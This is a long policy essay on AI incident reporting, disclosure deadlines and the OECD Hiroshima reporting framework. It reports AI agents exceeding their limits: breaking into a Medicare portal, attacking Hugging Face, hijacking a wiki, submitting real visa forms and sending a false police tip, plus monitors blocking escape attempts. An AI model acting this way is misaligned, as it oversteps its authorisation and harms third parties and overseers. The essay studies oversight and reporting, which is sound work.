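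California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, state officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. This may be because nobody was physically hurt. But a threshold that excludes an attack by hundreds of agents on a major technology company is too high to give the state much warning. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake.

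The EU code of practice explicitly requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents.

Where no definition of an incident applies, the developer decides for itself what counts as one. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The wiki's owner might have considered it a security incident.

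In October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) proposed a more useful test. Their guidance defines a "control incident" by what the AI agent did, whether or not anyone outside the developer is harmed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agent must have taken significant actions without instruction and compromised the controls its operator had set. A jailbreak does not count, because a person is deliberately making the model misbehave.

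Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The new definition seems to fit this case well, while a definition based on harm would probably miss it.

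The new definition also has a gap, because it refers to the operator's controls. If an agent gets past a stranger's password protection and its operator never told it not to, a developer could argue that no control incident took place. The definition should also cover unauthorised access to other people's systems.

Near misses are the most disputed category. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include them, whereas the Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, because officials could miss serious reports among many minor ones. The Forum's members have an interest in the answer, since they would have to write the reports, but the concern is real. If a developer's monitors block 400 attempted escapes a month, one monthly table, with full reports on the few attempts that got past a safeguard, would give officials most of the useful information for much less work than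 400 separate notices.

### Whom to tell

An affected organisation needs to know what the model accessed, when, how it got in and whom to contact. A government also wants to know whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government body receiving reports needs secure systems for handling the information, enough technical knowledge to understand it, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They accept that few governments have all four in one place, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

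They would also share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers, but only if those developers contribute too. Only government would receive details of how a company trains its models. This division makes sense for general lessons, but an affected organisation should never have to contribute anything to get a warning.

The developer should notify the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity agency at the same time, because the organisation may be a small business with no security staff, or a large agency where the message takes days to reach the right person.

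### How soon: the Medicare case

A case in Australia shows how separate delays can add up. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Most of the dates below come from nearly 100 pages of government messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

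| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 89 |
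| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 98 |

(The intrusion took place early on 19 June in Australia, so the gap before the email was 83 days by the Australian calendar.)

The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The model had also visited three other government websites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called those visits "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

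OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect the intrusion. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this, because such deadlines normally start at discovery. Detecting intrusions sooner requires monitoring. OpenAI found this one only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government's own systems also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

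OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. A deadline would address this delay. If OpenAI had sent its notice within 72 hours of documenting the incident, the total would have fallen from 84 days to 58. If it had instead detected the intrusion at once but still spent 29 days investigating, the total would have been 29 days. Both remedies are worth having, but faster detection would have saved more time in this case.

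Services Australia caused the next delay. Its staff checked the mailbox once a day, a weekend passed, and they needed time to confirm the flaw, so the portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI had described how to break into it. OpenAI chose a poor address for the notice, although it was the one Services Australia gave the public for reporting security problems. A staffed national contact point with a duty to pass notices on would have helped more than a shorter deadline for the developer.

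In another case, nearly all of the delay came before the company detected the incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, so a strict reporting deadline might have saved a few days out of more than two months. In September, Google confirmed an event that had happened in May. The remedy there also depends on how long Google took to discover the event and how long it then took to decide what to say.

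Deadlines that run from discovery can discourage developers from looking for incidents, because the deadline never starts if a company doesn't review its old test runs. OpenAI has proposed a partial solution by asking California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, this would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

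Existing deadlines vary widely. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A similar five-day rule in Australia would have required OpenAI to give notice by 17 August.

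### How much to investigate first

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australians a full account, but now accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. The wish to be accurate is understandable, because a developer that warns organisations about intrusions that never happened wastes their time, and they may not read its next warning carefully.

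The Forum shares this concern, warning in its brief that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they depend on the developer already knowing the cause and full impact. That is a good argument against demanding a complete report in three days, but a weaker one against demanding a short warning in that time.

Whether to warn early depends on how likely the incident is to be real. Let *r* be that probability, *H* the harm a real victim avoids by hearing now rather than later, and *F* the harm a false alarm does. An early warning is worthwhile if *rH* exceeds (1 − *r*)*F*, which means *r* must exceed *F*/(*F* + *H*). If *H* is 9 and *F* is 1, the developer should send the warning once it is more than 10% sure the incident is real. Waiting until it is 90% sure makes sense only if a false alarm does nine times as much harm as an early warning prevents.

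These figures are invented, and *F* rises as false alarms accumulate, because recipients stop trusting warnings. But in the Medicare case *H* was potentially large, since the flaw let anyone run commands on the server without an account. Services Australia would have spent a few days checking a false alarm. OpenAI should therefore have sent a warning well before it finished investigating.

On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied two days later that the company contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He gave no deadline and said that OpenAI was waiting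 to see whether Singapore would set one.

"Immediately" sets no firm deadline if the developer decides when it is confident. OpenAI could have kept this promise in August and still taken weeks to become confident. However, Lehane fairly pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A developer with affected parties in 20 countries could face a different expectation in each.

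Staged reports avoid most of this conflict. The EU code already works this way, with a first report, regular updates while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report after it ends. The draft deadlines of the Shared AI Findings Exchange follow a similar pattern. A first notice could be half a page long:

- what the developer has seen, and how sure it is;
- the systems and dates involved;
- any step the recipient should take now;
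- a person to call at any hour;
- the date of the next update.

Developers should label the findings in their first notice as provisional. Anthropic had to revise its early explanation of its own evaluation incidents, and developers will withhold information if people treat an honest correction as proof of a cover-up.

### What to publish

Some details should stay private until the affected organisation has fixed the vulnerability. After that, there is less reason for secrecy, but the developer and the affected organisation may both still prefer it. On 18 September, Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual consent. Meanwhile, staff in the minister's office were asking whether OpenAI would announce the breach under its new disclosure rules. In those rules, OpenAI had reportedly promised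 to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready to disclose, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

Lehane says that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it should name them. For findings from its review of old records, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did if the organisation declines to be named. Giving the organisation this choice is a reasonable default when it is a private company that did nothing wrong. It is less suitable for a public agency, whose officials might decline to avoid embarrassment over the agency's security.

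When publication is voluntary, the developer also chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. The company warned that its first six published cases were not a comprehensive account and did not show how often its models misbehave. Readers would learn more if every published case gave the dates when the event happened, when the developer discovered it and when it told those affected, because they could then calculate the delays.

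### How aviation encourages candour

Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Airlines and pilots have faced the same problem for decades.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976.

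The Shared AI Findings Exchange is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. That system keeps reports confidential, which makes it hard for employers and colleagues to use a report against the pilot who sent it. It also gives pilots limited immunity from FAA penalties if they report a violation within ten days, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and the immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations.

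The immunity is valuable to a pilot because the FAA might otherwise find out and impose a penalty. AI developers currently face few penalties for these incidents, so immunity from regulators offers them much less. They have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

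Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a technical description of an incident may identify the company responsible. A confidential report would also not have helped Services Australia, which needed to know about the flaw in its portal. The aviation model suits near misses, where nobody outside the company has to act immediately.

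It may also suit individual engineers better than companies. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it without asking the airline. A similar channel for AI staff would make it harder for managers to keep a warning inside the company.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

GovAI's brief argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports, investigates or learns from serious incidents. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, but the public heard about the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the victims or the AI companies. The brief makes seven proposals, most of which address a gap in the cases above.

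| GovAI's proposal | The gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Harm-based thresholds miss early warnings |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The models involved were often unreleased or in testing |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | OpenAI confirmed its role the week after Hugging Face's disclosure |
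| Specify which data developers must keep | Late discoveries depend on old records |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies fear that reports will become evidence against them |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | A report alone does not fix anything |

The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome it, and accepted that notification was currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Anthropic used that discretion to report the visa applications to the government, while OpenAI said nothing about the wiki. A common rule would also protect the more open company from looking worse because it reports more.

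The main objections to a reporting duty concern its side effects. The Forum fears that developers will share less with one another if what they say in a private forum can trigger a duty to report. It also points out that requiring reports does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them. Both concerns are reasons to draw the duty narrowly. If a model enters another organisation's system without permission, its developer should have to report the incident, regardless of what it has told competitors. Developers can report less serious behaviour through protected voluntary channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also argues for a mixed system, based on reporting systems in other sectors.

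Australia is moving towards mandatory incident reporting. On 10 November its government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies would have to report misbehaving models immediately. But UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reported that the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting. The deadline for reporting is still unclear. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, similar to what the FAA offers pilots. The government plans to put the legislation to parliament in 2027.

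The American position is less settled. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October 2026. It soon declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no penalties and no way to check compliance. For now, the duty therefore resembles a voluntary code, though its wording is firmer.

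The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The guidance on control incidents, which came out the day after his appointment, is explicitly voluntary. It advises developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies that wrote it.

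Mandatory reporting remained under consideration in mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force has 120 days from its creation to make recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027. It will have to choose a definition of a reportable incident and a reporting deadline, and it should also decide who will be available to receive reports. If Australia had already had a 72-hour rule, OpenAI's notice would have been due on Saturday 15 August, but it could still have gone to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

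## Collecting and comparing developers' reports

Governments learn from incident notices what went wrong on a particular occasion. Outsiders rely mostly on a developer's routine reports to judge how it manages risk the rest of the time, and they learn more if they can compare those reports with other developers'. Two reports are comparable if the developers answered the same question about the same kind of thing, so that any difference between the reports reflects a difference in practice.

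The main international attempt to collect developers' reports is the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework. The G7 had asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations apply the G7's code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

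### From questionnaire to publication

An organisation may file a report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues found that this rule excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima process. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, home of two developers that accepted the Seoul commitments. Chinese developers cannot file either, because China belongs to none of the three groups.

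The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists all 39 questions in the first version, grouped under seven themes.

| Theme | Questions | One of the things it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it restricts access to unreleased model weights |
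| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes its systems' capabilities and limitations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff in risk management |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research it pursues on security, bias and robustness |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

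Several of the 39 questions have multiple parts. One covers risk metrics and their caveats, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who report them, but it has a single answer box. An organisation that wrote only about its metrics would still seem to have answered the question.

The OECD checks that a report is complete but not that it is true. Under the rules it published for the pilot of version 2.0, its staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting information or for an extra report between annual reports. It may remove an organisation from its list of participants for ignoring such a request, for letting more than a year pass without reporting, or for acting in a way that contradicts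 its report. The last ground is potentially the strongest, but the OECD does not look for contradictions, so someone else would have to discover them.

The OECD estimates that completing the questionnaire takes about three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. A large developer could finish that quickly only by drawing on documents it had already written. That is acceptable, but a report produced so quickly is unlikely to contain much that the company had not already published.

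The OECD then publishes each report in full on its website and periodically analyses them as a group. Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis, published in September 2025, covered 20 reports but not Amazon's, which arrived a month later. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the analysis showed wide variation between reports, partly because the reporting tool had so little structure. For its next analysis, the OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026, but now says it will include those submitted by 15 January 2027.

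### Who has reported

Participation has grown, though from a low base.

| Period | Reports published or submitted |
|---|---|
| By early May 2025 | 19 |
| By late November 2025 | 24 |
| By the end of 2025 | 25 |
| June to September 2026, under version 2.0 | 31 |
| November 2026 | 4 |

These add up to 60 reports, but from only about 44 organisations, because some reported in both years. The OECD's list at the end of November 2026 suggests that 16 of the 25 organisations from 2025 had filed again. The other nine had gone more than a year without a new report.

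The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first 19 participants. All four appear to have reported again in 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. Amazon filed its first report in October 2025 but had not filed another by the end of November 2026, and Mistral AI had never filed one. According to the OECD (2026), both were among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them had done so, although the pledge required little more than filling in a form. Meta and xAI are not on the OECD's list for either year.

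Most of the growth has come from companies that build applications or use AI systems, rather than from developers of the most advanced models. Nine of the 31 reports filed between June and September 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in 2025. One was from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The OECD wants this wider range of companies, which may well help smaller ones learn from one another. But only a handful of the 31 reports are useful for checking whether developers of the most powerful models follow the G7 code.

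The organisations that helped design the questionnaire have also been slow to complete it. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that advised on it had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues counted.

### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues published the most detailed outside assessment of the first version in January 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. They read all 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for major developers and deployers, or represented civil society.

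The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail, and the figure is probably lower among people working in AI generally. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon Web Services. The study is nonetheless fairly critical of how large developers reported.

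Bogen and colleagues list the length of each report. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages and totalled 500, an average of about 21. Microsoft's was the longest. Anthropic's was 10 pages, less than half the length of the report from MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees. Length is a poor guide to substance, because about a third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents, and about a third answered some questions by referring to their own earlier answers.

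Organisations also differed in what they described. Thirteen reported on practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with documentation for specific models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten combined these perspectives or took another approach.

These differences arose partly from confusion. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, most of them Japanese companies. Participants said they had been unsure whether to describe particular models or company policy, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer. The researchers also found that the companies were writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own staff. A company that wants to reassure corporate customers about contracts will give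 different answers from one that hopes to impress students looking for jobs.

### How quickly the comparable set shrinks

Suppose an official wants to compare how developers manage risk and has 24 reports, which make 276 possible pairs. Companies that train models do different work from companies that use someone else's, so the official keeps only the eight reports written mainly from a developer's perspective. This keeps a third of the reports but only 28 pairs, about a tenth of the original number.

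To compare reports with the same scope, the official then keeps only the company-wide ones. If scope and perspective were unrelated, about four of the eight reports would be company-wide (8 × 13/24 ≈ 4.3), which leaves six pairs to compare. If a third of those reports relied on links instead of giving answers, about three reports and three pairs would remain.

| Reports kept | Number | Possible pairs |
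|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 276 |
| Written mainly as a developer | 8 | 28 |
| Also company-wide | about 4 | about 6 |
| Also answered mostly in the text | about 3 | about 3 |

Only the figures in the first two rows are firm. The true overlap could be larger or smaller, because large developers may have favoured a particular scope and probably used more links. An official could also extract some developer information from the ten hybrid reports, but would have to work out which sentences were about models the company had built itself.

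Flexibility had advantages in the first year. A fixed form designed for OpenAI would have been useless to a consultancy or a telephone company, and many of the 24 organisations might not have taken part. But comparability is one of the framework's stated purposes, and better analysis can't make the answers comparable if the organisations were describing different things.

### Two answers about identifying risks

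The first version included a question on how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks throughout the life of an AI system. In response, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) only refers readers to three sections of the company's website, on risk assessments, monitoring after deployment, and information sharing.

Version 2.0 asks almost the same question and adds others about agents. The OECD quotes part of one answer, from the micro-enterprise that assesses which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action". The two answers are not directly comparable because they come from different years and very different organisations. But a reader can learn from the second what the company examines and worries about, without consulting another source.

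Anthropic's answers link to its *Voluntary commitments* page, which describes consultations with outside experts, evaluations by METR and by the British and American government institutes, and tests for deception, jailbreaking, fraud and incitement to violence. A ranking based only on the answers would put the micro-enterprise ahead and one that included the linked material would probably put Anthropic far ahead, though neither would show how well the practices work.

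The links cause a further problem because the pages they lead to can change after a report is filed. Anthropic's web page calls the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the institute received only in June 2025, two months after Anthropic filed its report. Someone who follows the link today therefore reads an answer that the company rewrote after filing, and cannot tell from the report what the page originally contained. Bogen and colleagues warned about this and suggested that organisations copy the relevant text into their answers even when they have published it elsewhere.

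Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 do little more than direct the reader to its website. This is a reasonable approach for a company that reports under several codes, since it can maintain one set of documents instead of a separate set for each. But a direct answer can be much more useful. Asked about staff training, Anthropic wrote that all employees receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy during their induction. Another company could compare its own training with that, and an assessor could ask to see the attendance records.

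### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It aimed to make reporting simpler for small companies and the results easier to compare. A more structured form can serve both aims, though they usually conflict.

The tick-boxes are the biggest change. The first version asked how and when, "if at all", testing takes place in secure environments. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists 15 security measures for testing, including network isolation, limits on outbound internet access and audit logging, and asks which team is responsible. Organisations can also now indicate which of a dozen groups, including public authorities and business customers, have access to their channels for reporting risks and incidents, and whether that access is permanent or depends on the circumstances.

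The separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers should also save some companies time. Under the first version, TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Similar companies can now tell more easily which questions to skip.

Some of the written questions are more probing too. Version 2.0 asks who has the authority to deploy a model or system, what evidence they require, whose approval they need and which safeguards must be in place. Bogen and colleagues had recommended something similar four months earlier. The question does not cover a decision to halt training, which a developer may need to make long before a model is ready to deploy.

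Organisations may tick every role that applies to them, and a company such as Microsoft could reasonably tick all three. If it then ticks "independent third-party red teaming", readers cannot tell whether outsiders test the models it trains, the products it sells or the tools its own staff use. The OECD could fix this by asking companies with several roles to answer the most important questions separately for each role.

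Organisations do not have to state their size, which makes it harder to compare small companies with one another. For a few questions, organisations may describe their approach in general terms instead of ticking the boxes, so an empty box does not always mean that the practice is absent.

### What a count of ticks leaves out

Practices are easier to count from tick-box answers than from 500 pages of prose. The OECD has already done this for organisations with AI agents, and governments can use such figures to see how common each practice is.

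However, a tick does not measure quality. Two developers could both tick the box for outside red teaming even if one gives an independent team six weeks with every major model before release and the other hired a consultant for two days in 2024. Each would add one to the total, while a company with an excellent internal team but no outside testers would add nothing.

A tick also doesn't show that a measure works, because even an honest and careful respondent may not know when a measure has failed. Before July 2026, for example, Anthropic could have ticked the box for isolated test environments in good faith, since it believed that the environments in its cybersecurity tests had no internet connection.

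The list of options may also influence the answers. An open question about secure testing shows which measures an organisation thinks of for itself. If the organisation is instead given a list of 15 measures the OECD considers relevant, a compliance officer may tick 12 of them on the basis of a policy document. The share of companies reporting a practice could rise considerably between the two versions without any company changing what it does.

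Changes in who takes part can also mislead readers. Suppose 80% of the 25 organisations in the first year had a certain practice, as did 80% of the 16 that returned. If only 40% of the 15 newcomers in the main 2026 group had it, the overall rate would fall from 80% to about 61%, even though no participant had become less careful. The OECD should therefore publish separate figures for returning organisations and newcomers whenever it reports a trend.

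Three short fields beside each important ticked box would solve some of these problems: when the practice began, what share of releases it covers, and when the organisation last used it. An answer such as "Since March 2025, four of six releases, most recently in August" takes seconds to read and is hard to write about a practice that exists only on paper. Small companies could use the same format, so the extra burden would be modest.

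### Should anyone rank the reports?

When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They feared that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage organisations from taking part, and lead companies to write flattering reports instead of open ones. Some interviewees argued that publishing even a modest report deserves celebration. The researchers largely agreed, and concluded that the framework should recognise effort and that any evaluation should be qualitative and consider context.

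Some kinds of scoring would punish honesty, as the participants feared. Suppose one developer reports that its last internal review found nine faults, of which it has repaired six, while another writes only that it conducts regular reviews. A ranking that deducts points for faults would put the vaguer company first, giving the other a reason to be vague the next year. Rewarding specific answers would reverse the order. The participants' objection is therefore stronger against scoring how safe a company seems than against scoring how much it explains, although the scoring of the White House commitments suggests that companies can learn to write for the second kind of test too.

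Without any comparison, however, reputation can do little to improve conduct. Bogen and colleagues note that a company with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell that it is better than its peers. The OECD lists every organisation that completes the process under the same "HAIP Brand", whether its answers are detailed or evasive. This encourages the adverse selection that Lenox described, because a company with weak practices can share the credit for a few hours' work. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparability for a less respectable reason, which is that it would expose gaps in their practices.

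Both sides are partly right, because a voluntary system loses participants if it is too harsh and loses its value if it is too lenient. Losing the developers of the most advanced models would matter most. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped out, the framework could provide very little information about those models, whereas losing 20 small firms would leave the OECD knowing less about how AI governance is spreading.

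However, the reports are public, so anyone can already rank them, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute rank developers using other evidence. The OECD cannot prevent this, but it can influence whether the people doing it have comparable answers to work with. It should probably publish no overall ranking but make it easy to see every developer's answer to a given question on a single page. Researchers could then produce their own rankings and defend their criteria, and companies that disagreed could point to the same evidence.

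Such a page would also help customers and governments reward good reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would be a much stronger incentive than the logo that the Tokyo researchers proposed for participants. But procurement officers can judge reports fairly only if "meaningful" has a definition, and a company that loses a contract because of its report will want to know the definition.

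### What a government needs in order to use the reports

Even when developers' reports are good, a government needs at least five things to use them. Existing arrangements supply part of each.

| Need | What exists | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Version 2.0 defines each role and some technical terms | Agreed meanings for words such as "incident" and "robustness" |
| A database | The OECD's list, which users can search by keyword, country and period | Filters for role, size and question; dated copies of linked pages |
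| Technical staff | Government AI institutes and offices | Named people with time set aside for reports |
| Follow-up questions | The OECD may request more information | A route for governments' questions, with a deadline for answers |
| Exchange with other governments | A Friends Group of 57 countries that support the Hiroshima process | Rules for sharing confidential answers |

Two developers' reports of no serious incidents are comparable only if both developers mean the same thing by "incident". California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face attack while the EU's code covered it, so a company could accurately report no incidents under California's definition and one under the EU's. The Tokyo researchers proposed a shared glossary because companies also used words such as "safety" in different ways.

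Governments could also borrow definitions from one another's rules. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, of version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it, but officials should not assume that an answer given for one purpose will satisfy the other.

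The reports are already online, but they would be easier to compare in a database. Each answer would have a separate record showing the organisation, its role, the model or product concerned, the date, and whether the practice is planned, reported or confirmed by somebody else. The database would also keep a copy of any linked page as it stood when the organisation filed its report. An official could then find out in seconds which developers had changed their answer about model weights since last year.

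One person reading at three minutes a page could get through the first 500 pages of reports in 25 hours, but studying them properly takes longer. The eight reports written mainly from a developer's perspective contain 312 answers. A technical analyst who spent half an hour on each, following links and comparing the answer with the company's other publications, would need 156 hours, or about a month.

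The hard part is finding analysts who can spot what a report leaves out, such as how much time the testers had. People with that knowledge can usually earn much more at the companies that write the reports.

Governments have invested very different amounts in such expertise. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, the European Commission said its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American institute. These figures date from when the bodies were being set up, and they cover far more than reading reports, because the British and American institutes test models and the AI Office administers the EU's rules for AI models. The number of staff hours each body spends analysing developers' reports would be more informative, and governments could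 easily publish it every year.

A report is often out of date by the time anyone reads it, so officials may need to ask follow-up questions. The OECD's list assigns Anthropic's 2026 report to the second quarter but gives 2 October as its publication date. In between, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its security tests. An official reading the report in October would want to ask whether its answers about secure testing were still accurate and what the company would now add.

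The OECD's rules allow this, since the OECD can request an additional report and remove a participant that fails to respond. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations should update their reports after a major incident, a significant jump in capability or a new kind of deployment, as well as every year. That would be a sensible minimum for developers of the most advanced models but might be excessive for a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' letters.

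Good follow-up questions are narrow. "Please tell us more about your red teaming" will produce another paragraph of generalities, whereas "How many days did outside testers have with your latest model, did they test the version you released, and what did you change as a result?" requires three facts. A company that declines to give these facts publicly may still give them in confidence, and if it refuses that too, the refusal would be worth recording.

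**Exchange with other governments.** Most of the leading developers are American, so other governments depend heavily on what those companies choose to tell them. If eight governments each send a developer ten questions, it receives 80, many of them nearly identical. If the governments agree on a common list and share the replies, the developer might have to answer only ten or 15. It would have good reason to prefer this if it trusted all eight to keep its answers secure.

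That condition may be difficult to meet. A developer might trust the British institute with details of a dangerous capability but not want them to reach a country with weaker security or a government-backed competitor. Governments could start by sharing only the questions they have asked and whether the company answered. Each would then know which government to ask for more detail, and they could compare the answers if a developer seemed to be telling them different things.

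## Checking the reports and acting on a broken commitment

A developer can answer every question governments send it and still be mistaken about its safeguards, or lie about them. Verification means checking the developer's statements against evidence it does not control. The OECD checks only that Hiroshima reports are complete, so someone else has to verify them.

| Check | What it can reveal | Access it needs | Who pays |
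|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Whether a company's controls exist and work | Records, staff and systems across the company | Usually the developer |
| Government testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a particular model | The model, preferably before release | Taxpayers |
| Embedded evaluators | How models behave in training and internal use | Close to an employee's | The developer, or the evaluators' donors |
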